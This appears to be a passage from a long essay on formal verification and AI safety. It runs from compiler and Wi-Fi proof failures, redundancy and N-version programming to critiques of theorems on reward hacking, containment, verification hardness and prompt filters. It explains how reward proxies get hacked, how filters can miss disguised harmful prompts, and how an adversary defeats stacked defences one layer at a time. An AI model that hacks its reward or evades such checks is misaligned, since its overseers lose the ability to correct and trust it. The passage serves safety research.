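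In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study that ran the same tests on CompCert and on unverified compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result under the rules of the language. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

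That includes CompCert, in which they found eight such errors and a handful of crashes. Six were in the front end, which reads the C program first and which the proof did not yet cover. For example, the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)` compares −1 with either 0 or 1, so it should always be true, but CompCert's translation made it false. The other two came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. The next program in the chain rejected the oversized number.

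Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang's group tested the new development version for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it produced wrong code. The kinds of errors they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler were absent from CompCert. This comparison is more informative than the HACMS trials because it applied one method to verified and unverified products of the same type. It is limited because Csmith searches at random and uses only part of the C language.

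### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives if one of them fails. The computers follow a protocol to keep their copies consistent, and such protocols are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

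| System | Protocol | Code linking it to the network and disk | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| IronFleet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the bugs in the linking code came from wrong assumptions about its environment. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't distinguish them from spaces and line breaks in a user's data, so a user could hide extra commands inside one request. SQL injection exploits the same kind of mistake. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose the data. Four of its other bugs involved messages that arrived in pieces, log entries cut short by a crash, and messages too large to handle. In another, the server treated a temporary failure to open the backup as if no backup existed.

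Chapar's designers assumed that the network would neither lose nor repeat messages, but they used a transmission method that can do both. This caused two bugs. The third bug left fragments of messages that failed to send in memory, where they could be added to later messages.

Verdi's eighth bug is the only one that directly involved verified code. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from that code ran out of memory and crashed the server. The proof did not cover memory limits, so the function was correct only on a machine that never runs out of memory.

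The two errors in specifications made proofs weaker than they appeared. Chapar's check on a photo-sharing program was supposed to confirm that a photo had arrived along with the post announcing it, but it tested for the post twice instead, so it could never fail. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out a repeated request only once. The program had this protection anyway, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable it. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the requirement part of the property they had set out to prove.

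Of the three faults in IronFleet's tools, two could make them accept an incorrect program, and the third stopped verification from running at all.

The study found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, while its review of known bugs in mature unverified systems found many, so it does not prove that verification fails. The 16 bugs in the verified systems were concentrated around interfaces of a few hundred lines, which people can test separately. The researchers' testing kit detected 13 of them. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in the linking layer.

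Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected to the comparison and argued that a fair test would give different techniques the same resources and see which produced the most reliable software. This is reasonable, since 20 person-years of careful testing would presumably improve most programs of 8,700 lines. But the objection is more about whether proof is worth the money than about whether the proved parts are correct.

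### A Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

WPA2 has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the mid-2000s. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that the key stays secret and that an outsider can't forge the messages. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that worked, in one form or another, on nearly every Wi-Fi device.

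The phone starts using the key after the third message and then sends the fourth. If the fourth gets lost, the access point repeats the third. Many phones then installed the same key again and reset a counter to its starting value. Wi-Fi encryption combines the key with this counter to produce the digits that hide each packet of data, so after a reset the same digits hid new packets. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the fourth message, and could then compare packets much as the Venona codebreakers compared messages from duplicated pads. Worse, some Android and Linux devices replaced the key with zeros.

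The attacker never learned the key from the exchange and never forged a message, so everything He and colleagues had proved was still true. Their model ended once the two sides had agreed on a key. It did not include installing the key, so it could not represent the key being installed twice.

Manufacturers fixed the problem by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues proved the repaired protocol secure in a more detailed model that includes key installation and the counters. As with Needham and Schroeder's protocol, a small repair removed the flaw under stated assumptions. The list of assumptions is shorter than in 2005, but nobody can prove that it is complete.

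### The proofs of 2026

Until recently, proofs took so much work that they were mostly limited to small, critical programs. In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, published proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude had written the proofs in a few weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents such proofs as a way to rule out bugs that AI can now easily find and exploit.

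The proofs build on fuzz tests, small programs that feed large amounts of random data to a library and watch for crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input causes a crash, rather than checking only a sample of inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each of 239 compiled test programs finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits.

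The guarantee has these bounds:

- It covers the parts of a library that the test program can reach, in the way that the test program uses them.
- Each program runs a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time, and includes all its supporting code in one file.
- The processor is a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.
- Apart from the tests' internal checks, the proofs concern crashes and memory errors. A library could give a wrong answer and still satisfy them.

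OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs do not cover problems with multiple threads, code loaded while a program runs, or faulty hardware. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a common library for reading structured text. Some of the proofs therefore apply to a repaired version rather than the one already in use. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it could not prove.

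Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, from November 2026, aimed to prove richer properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the reference code for Signal, the protocol that protects messages in Signal and WhatsApp. The proofs cover secrecy, authentication, and recovery after an attacker has stolen some keys. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), they apply only to a small test program for two-person conversations, exclude key generation, and assume that the underlying ciphers are sound. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December show that this last assumption can fail.

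*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. They also put two old bugs back into the program, and in both cases obtained a proof that it now violated the security theorem. This is a useful check on a specification, and IronFleet's specification failed it when Fonseca and colleagues removed seven lines' worth of protection.

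Nobody needs to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, because Lean checks them. But people do need to read the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proof rests on, which is three times the length of seL4's C code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and how to model the surroundings. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that proofs about compiled programs, such as those in all three of these projects, remove the need to trust a compiler. But proposals to prove AI systems safe face the problem that "gives no harmful advice", unlike "does not crash", is hard to state precisely.

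### Backup layers

When engineers can't prove that one layer is perfect, they add others. Suppose three layers each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, the chance that a case gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if one dangerous case in a thousand falls into a blind spot that all three share, about one in a thousand will get through, even though each layer still misses about 1% when tested alone.

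A fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely change that rate, while one that caught 99% of the cases in the blind spot would reduce it to about one in 100,000. Testing each layer in isolation can't show how much a new layer would add, because that depends on what the others miss.

The best-known picture of this is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason gave in the 1990s. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people on the spot. Others come from earlier decisions about design, staffing or maintenance, and may go unnoticed for years. The model is useful for organising an accident investigation, but it contains no estimate of how often the holes line up.

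The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two guidance computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same program, reused from Ariane 4. The new rocket gained sideways speed faster than the old one, so on both computers a number became too large for the space allotted to it. The backup shut down first, the main computer followed 72 milliseconds later, and the rocket soon broke up. The second computer was good protection against a faulty component, but it couldn't protect against an error in the program both computers ran.

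### The Knight-Leveson experiment

One remedy is to have different people write each program. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, began promoting this idea in the 1970s as N-version programming, in which several teams work from one specification and the computer uses the majority answer. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25, tested the assumption that such programs fail independently.

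Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program they had checked especially carefully.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

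The students hadn't copied from each other, and some of the programs that failed together contained quite different mistakes. The likeliest explanation is that some inputs were simply harder than others, such as those with awkward arrangements of points in the geometry. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the mathematics a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. The chance that two separately written versions both fail on a random input is then

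E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if programs fail independently. The second, the variance, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard enough that half of all programmers get it wrong, and nobody gets the other inputs wrong. Each program then fails on one input in 200. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in 40,000, but they actually both fail on one in 400.

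#### The replies

Avizienis and colleagues objected that the experiment did not represent N-version programming as they recommended it, because the programmers were students, the development process was loose, and 200 tests were too few to weed out poor versions. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested one assumption, that versions fail independently, and found it false. They had never claimed that extra versions were useless. The objections limit what the experiment can show about professional teams. A later experiment for NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, also found more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

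Knight and Leveson's data also support redundancy. A single version failed on average about 700 times in the million tests. If one picks three versions at random and counts a failure whenever at least two of them are wrong, the average falls to about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Les Hatton used the same experiment in 1997 to argue that three ordinary versions could be more reliable than one very good one. However, if the versions had failed independently, at least two of the three would have been wrong only about once in the million tests. An engineer who assumed independence would still have been right to add the backups, but would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty.

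Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can do better. If two versions come from different methods, with difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then even rarer than independence predicts. The Therac-20's safety circuits had this advantage, since quick typing confused only the software. The same reasoning applies to proof checkers. Six of them accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Novaknown reports is 17.4 million lines long. The extra five add the most assurance if they were written separately and in different ways.

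All these calculations concern inputs that aren't chosen to get past the defences, but an adversary looks for holes. Suppose again that three independent layers each let through one attempt in a hundred. An attacker who learns only whether an attempt succeeded overall needs about a million tries. If the attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt, and can keep a trick that beats one layer while working on the next, they need only about a hundred tries per layer, or 300 in all. Hobbs used the same method to open the Chubb lock, working on one lever at a time.

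## Theorems about AI systems

Programmers write the rules of a kernel or a compiler line by line. A language model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, so it may follow rules that nobody chose. Since 2016, researchers have published theorems meant to show that nobody can make such a system safe, or that nobody can prove it safe. Much of the mathematics is correct, but several of the papers draw conclusions that it doesn't support.

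The distinction between safe and useful systems explains many of the disagreements. A system is safe if it never does anything its specification forbids, and useful if it also does what people want often enough to be worth running. A strongbox that never opens is safe but useless, and so is a chatbot that refuses every request. A theorem that rules out safe AI must therefore require the AI to be useful, or that chatbot is a counterexample. Refusing isn't always safe, however, because an autopilot that stops flying the aircraft may kill everyone on board.

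### Imperfect rewards

Developers train many AI systems with a numerical reward that stands in for something harder to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise such a stand-in, or proxy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

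J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can only gain a point by cleaning one more of those two rooms, and at worst it then leaves the kitchen dirty, so the number of clean rooms doesn't fall. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms.

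The result also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the true reward is the number of clean rooms, the proxy is one point for a completely clean house, and the robot has three policies:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean every room | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean two rooms | 2 | 0 |
| C: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks A first and gives B and C the same rank. It leaves out a difference in true reward but never reverses one, so it is unhackable for these three policies. If the robot instead tosses a coin each morning and follows A on heads and C on tails, its average true reward is 1.5 and its average proxy score is 0.5. The proxy ranks this new policy above B, although B has a higher true reward.

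Giving B a different proxy score, b, fixes the problem only if b = 2/3, which makes the proxy exactly a third of the true reward for every policy. A robot that follows A with probability p and C otherwise earns 3p in true reward, compared with 2 for B, and p on the proxy, compared with b. If b is less than 2/3, any p between b and 2/3 makes the robot worse than B but gives it a higher proxy score. If b is more than 2/3, any p between 2/3 and b makes the robot better than B but gives it a lower proxy score.

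Skalse and colleagues proved a general version for environments with finitely many situations and actions. If the set of policies has "volume", meaning that it includes every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies as the true reward does or be useless because one of the two rewards is constant. Both rewards are weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so if neither is constant and they don't increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds when only policies that are nearly optimal, or that rarely act at random, are considered, because those sets have volume too.

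For a finite set of policies, an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies. A pair has to tie before it reverses, so the reward at the first tie misses a difference between policies without reversing any. Some infinite sets also have such a proxy. For example, if the robot may mix B with C but not with A, it has infinitely many policies, but the original proxy gives all the mixtures zero and reverses nothing.

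The theorem about volume may not cover a real language model. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers can express only a thin slice of the possible policies for texts of 1,000 tokens, because describing all those policies would take more than 10^5000 numbers. Skalse and colleagues leave the case of infinite sets without volume partly open.

The definition also doesn't depend on how much harm a reversal does. If b is 0.66 instead of 2/3, the proxy is hackable, but choosing a mixture over B can lose at most 0.02 of a room. Even with b = 0, the best policy, A, still has the highest proxy score. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it also counts policies that training is very unlikely to find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change.

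Later work defines reward hacking more narrowly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and that optimising the proxy produce a policy worse than the starting one. In the example, a robot that starts with B and maximises the proxy ends up with A, which is an improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a reward rules out hacking in this sense. An imperfect reward can therefore be good enough, even when none is perfectly safe.

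### Predicting harm

Even with a perfect definition of harm, someone would have to check that a system avoids it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021) applies the halting problem to a machine far more intelligent than people. The paper assumes that the machine can run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one command that harms people.

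The proof is essentially the earlier one about printing a password, except that the program runs an arbitrary calculation and issues the harmful command if the calculation finishes. No checker can predict in every case whether the program will issue the command, so the paper concludes that containment is impossible. It defines a control strategy as one that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Sealing the machine in a box doesn't count, because the box also stops harmless actions.

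The proof requires predicting, before the machine starts, whether it will ever reach the harmful command. A guard that watches the machine as it runs has an easier job, because it can let the calculation go on for as long as necessary and block the command if the machine reaches it. The guard must still recognise harm, which is easy in the proof, where one command is labelled harmful, but much harder in practice, where the same email can be harmless or disastrous.

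Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can solve this for every size. When they wrote, researchers had not settled about 40 machines with five working states. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a machine-checked proof, which solved the five-state problem even though the general one is undecidable. The winning machine, which two researchers found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps.

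The paper dismisses formal verification for superintelligence because verification works only on restricted programs and inputs. According to the paper, a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change couldn't work under such restrictions. That is a forecast about what useful machines will need, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Checking every input

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could try every input. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that this is infeasible in practice because checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. For problems in this class, a "no" answer has a short proof (here, one input that leads to harm). But no known method solves coNP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most experts think none exists.

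The proof turns a logical formula with m yes/no variables into an AI system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and harmfully on all others. The system is therefore safe if and only if the formula is always true. A fast safety checker could then quickly decide whether any given formula is always true, which is a standard coNP-complete problem. With 300 variables, checking every input would mean trying about 2 × 10^90 of them.

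But it isn't always necessary to try every case. Anyone can see that "A or not A" is true whatever the values of A and the other 299 variables. The theorem shows that some systems are hard to check, but a designer can choose one that isn't.

Yao also claims that the barrier covers practical error rates such as one in a billion. The proof covers only rates below 2^−m, where m is the number of yes/no inputs. With 29 inputs, that includes one in a billion, but an ordinary computer can often test all of the roughly 537 million possible combinations. With 30 or more, one in a billion is too high for the theorem to apply. About three billion random tests without a failure could support such a rate, though not against an adversary.

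Another of Yao's theorems states that safe systems have "measure zero", so a random choice of settings has no chance of producing one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe system unsafe. This is false for systems with a safety margin. If a boiler is safe at any thermostat setting below 60 degrees, it is safe at 50 and at all nearby settings. Random choice also produced some low-hazard policies in Yao's own experiment, where 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the paper's threshold of 1%.

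Yao also calculates that if only one possible behaviour is safe, a behaviour chosen at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being safe when there are two yes/no inputs, and about a 1 in 10^308 chance when there are ten. The first figure matches the strongbox with two buttons. But a designer who knows the specification can write down the correct design instead of choosing at random. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the difficulty of verification to specifications that never change, but leaves open whether a specification that people kept revising would be easier to check against.

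### Certificates of safety

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, considers procedures that issue certificates of safety. A procedure is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it certifies every safe one over the whole range of inputs. It is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three properties, assuming that the hardest problems in classes like Yao's have no fast solution. Any two are possible:

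- Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponentially long.
- Bound propagation is sound and tractable but fails to certify some safe systems.
- Passing every system whose score exceeds a threshold is quick, and it misses nothing as measured by that score, but some of the systems it passes may be unsafe.

Bound propagation follows ranges of values through a network instead of single values. Suppose a network computes 1 + x − x for some x between 0 and 1. The output is always 1. But a method that treats the two occurrences of x as separate ranges finds only that the output is between 0 and 2, so it can't certify that the output is always at least 0.5.

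Agarwal tried this method on a network with two inputs and 32 internal units, trained to give at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The method certified up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for the whole of it. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points and may break the rule somewhere, so this result doesn't show that the method missed a safe network. An exact method could easily settle the question, because 32 units of this kind divide the square into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so a computer only has to check the corners. This check is easy because the network is tiny, whereas the theorem concerns how the work grows with network size.

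Part of the argument is also narrower than the conclusion, because it assumes that the verifier can learn about the system only by trying n inputs. It shows that a sound verifier of this kind must miss at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of the relevant cases. But under Agarwal's definition, the verifier is given the system itself. A verifier that can read the program "always return 1" can tell without running it that it never returns 0.

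The first version of the paper also argued that two networks can behave identically while differing inside. This is a serious concern if they have behaved identically only in tests, but networks that behave identically on every possible input are equally safe to use. The revision of May 2026 relies on the other two arguments. Agarwal also notes that the undecidability results require a system that can run every program, which deployed language models strictly cannot do. The paper sensibly advises that safety claims should specify which of the three properties they give up and which inputs they cover, and this advice doesn't depend on the details above.

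Two other papers from 2026 reach similar results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that a verifier covering infinitely many situations is subject to Rice's theorem, while a certificate for one finite system doesn't extend to others. People who want to use that one system don't need the certificate to cover others. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof that checking even simple properties of an idealised transformer, the type of network behind language models, can require memory that grows exponentially, but concedes that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

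### Designs that people can check

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no general method can check every AI system, and recommend building systems from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. If the input has L bits, a checker can try all 2^L possible inputs, so whether the network meets a given requirement is decidable. For an input as large as a photograph, however, the check would never finish in practice.

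Their less demanding method uses a judge program to check each output and replace any it rejects with a default it accepts. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might output 1.3. If the judge changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0, the final answer is always a valid probability, whatever happens inside the network.

The guarantee requires a system that halts, because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. A language model running in a loop, such as an agent repeatedly choosing its next action, might never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned. A judge that looks at one output at a time can still miss harm that builds up over several.

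The judge for probabilities takes a line or two of code. Nobody knows how to write such a judge for harmful advice, so developers often use another AI model as a filter.

### Filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on what filters can do. Its main theorem is about a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. The theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internals when in use, and must pass most innocent prompts, of which there are very many. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to set but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

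Under these assumptions, for at least one model there is a source of harmful prompts that no filter of this kind can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof relies on the model having time for calculations that the filter doesn't have time for.

A filter that can't tell harmful prompts from innocent ones must pass almost the same share of each. If it passes 99% of innocent prompts, it also passes about 99% of harmful ones, and if it blocks all the harmful ones, it blocks nearly all the innocent ones. The theorem therefore rules out a filter for that model that is both safe and useful, but not one that is only safe. The theorem doesn't apply to a ticket machine that accepts only twenty fixed questions, because there are too few innocent prompts.

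The theorem states only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attack on Ethereum contracts took more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't justify their broader statement that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is "in principle, impossible", because the theorem doesn't cover every model.

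Ball and colleagues also prove that if one-way functions or public-key encryption exist, even much slower and more thorough filters can fail, though this result requires the model to cooperate with the attacker. Filters on a model's answers can fail too, even when they have more computing power than the model. The proof uses a standard of harm chosen so that no such filter can apply it, and Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. If a suitable method of watermarking text exists, the limits also extend to filters that rewrite prompts.

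Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions. The original time-lock puzzle relies on large numbers being hard to factor, but a powerful enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. Cryptographers have since built puzzles that should resist such computers.

Ball and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could act as a guard for other systems. The guard would have to be about as intelligent as the system it watched, and they ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One reply is that checking a result is sometimes far easier than finding it. For example, a small program can check a mathematical proof that only a very capable system could have found. But this works only if the result comes with something to check, which most advice does not.

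Lecture notes from MIT contain a more encouraging theorem, about a classifier that may decline to answer. Suppose a chemical is safe only below some unknown temperature, and tests have found it safe at 40 degrees and unsafe at 60. The classifier answers "safe" up to 40 and "unsafe" from 60, and declines in between, where the tests don't determine the answer. An adversary can make it decline but can't make it answer wrongly, and with enough tests it will rarely decline on ordinary questions.

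In the general version, the classifier searches for two rules that fit all the training examples but disagree about the new case, and declines to answer if it finds them. This assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class, that ordinary questions resemble the training examples, and that the search is feasible. Temperature limits easily satisfy the first assumption, but it is much less clear what class of rules would contain the right definition of a harmful request.

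### Gödel's theorem and safeguards

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev claims that for any set of safeguards, some prompts will evade them, and presents this as an extension of Gödel's theorem. If he were right, this would establish the link between Gödel's theorem and loopholes that Schneier's essay assumed.

The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print a million copies of the letter A, but a program that prints a million random letters usually has to be about as long as the text. Chaitin proved that every reliable proof checker has a limit n such that it can never confirm, for any text, that the shortest program is longer than n.

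Suppose a checker could confirm that no program shorter than 1,000,000 bits prints a particular text. A second program could then search through all texts and all proofs until it found a text confirmed in this way, and print it. This search program would need only the checker, some instructions and the number 1,000,000, which might take 50,000 bits in total. It would therefore print a text that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

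Vassilev applies this argument to a text x from the set of prompts that the safeguards block. A checker can't confirm the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". But this statement concerns the length of programs, not harm, and the safeguards already block x without confirming it. It therefore does not follow that some harmful prompt gets through.

A safeguard that refuses every prompt is a direct counterexample. It blocks infinitely many texts, including some for which nobody can prove the length of the shortest program that outputs them. A useful system can also be a counterexample. A calculator whose policy is to refuse any input containing a letter must also block infinitely many texts, and a simple scan catches all of them.

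Vassilev's version for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length, has another problem. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about x is false, yet Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm it as a limitation.

Vassilev also argues less formally that a finite set of rules can't anticipate every way of phrasing a request in an ambiguous language. This is plausible and resembles what Hart said about laws. But it is a claim about human foresight and the rules people have written so far, and Gödel's theorem gives it no further support. The paper's advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the safeguards is reasonable either way.

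*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses the same measure of complexity to reach a narrower result. For any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation, some behaviour complies with the policy but is too complex for the verifier to certify. A system that acts only when it has a certificate will therefore refuse some harmless actions, like a railway signal that shows stop when a wire breaks. A system that acts unless somebody has proved the action harmful can cause harm when that proof is missing.

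### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers to prove their AI systems safe, as engineers have done for parts of kernels and compilers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use that name for any approach with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
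- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a factory robot, the world model might describe how the arm moves, and the specification might forbid the arm from entering an area where people work. The verifier would check the commands before the arm carried them out. The AI that proposes the commands can remain a black box. None of the theorems above rules this out, because developers may choose a system and a specification for which a proof exists.

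Britain's research funding agency ARIA began a £59 million programme on this approach in 2024, led by Dalrymple. Of the three components, the verifier has probably advanced most since then. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and the proofs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026 for ordinary software support this. But those proofs are about programs running on a model of a processor, so they didn't need a model of people, diseases or an economy.

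Specifications are harder to write for open-ended systems. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a specification that covers everything people might want in every situation. Engineers already write limited specifications for robots and medical devices. A specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need to describe in detail how advice affects people. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Yao argues that no complete specification of a rule like "don't manipulate humans" can exist. If so, developers could still guarantee narrower properties, but they would have to describe them as narrower.

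The main objection is that the guarantee depends on an accurate world model, and the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety will be safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million, which a system taking one step a second would reach in under twelve days. Keeping it at 99.9% for a million steps would require an error rate of about one in a billion, and testing alone can rarely support a figure that low.

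They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs a model of only the events it relies on, while a guarantee needs one that covers every way the system might cause harm. The AI's model might also be in a form that people can't read or check.

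Their best reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can look for the false ones. But this doesn't ensure that anyone will notice what is missing. Twelve years passed before somebody exploited the step that the Wi-Fi proof left out.

People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow for a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier could require safety in every case. A wider range makes the guarantee depend less on predicting people correctly, but it also limits what the system can do. A self-driving car that had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did could hardly move along a busy street, because any of them might step in front of it.

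## Tests and operating records of AI systems

Companies already run AI systems that nobody has proved safe, so most of the evidence about these systems comes from tests and their record in use. After a failure, it also matters whether repairs converge, meaning that each round leaves fewer loopholes or makes the next one much harder to find. If repairs never converge, the patching claim is true in practice, even where a perfect design exists.

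### Attacks on Go programs

The board game Go gives the cleanest test, because its rules are fixed and the winner is clear. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then looks ahead from the suggested moves. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

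A perfect Go player exists in principle. Most versions of the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so the number of possible games is finite, and some strategy gets the best achievable result against every opponent. The claim that loopholes are unavoidable is therefore false for Go. However, no computer can find the perfect strategy for a full board. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the largest board anyone has solved is 5 by 5 points, or possibly 5 by 6.

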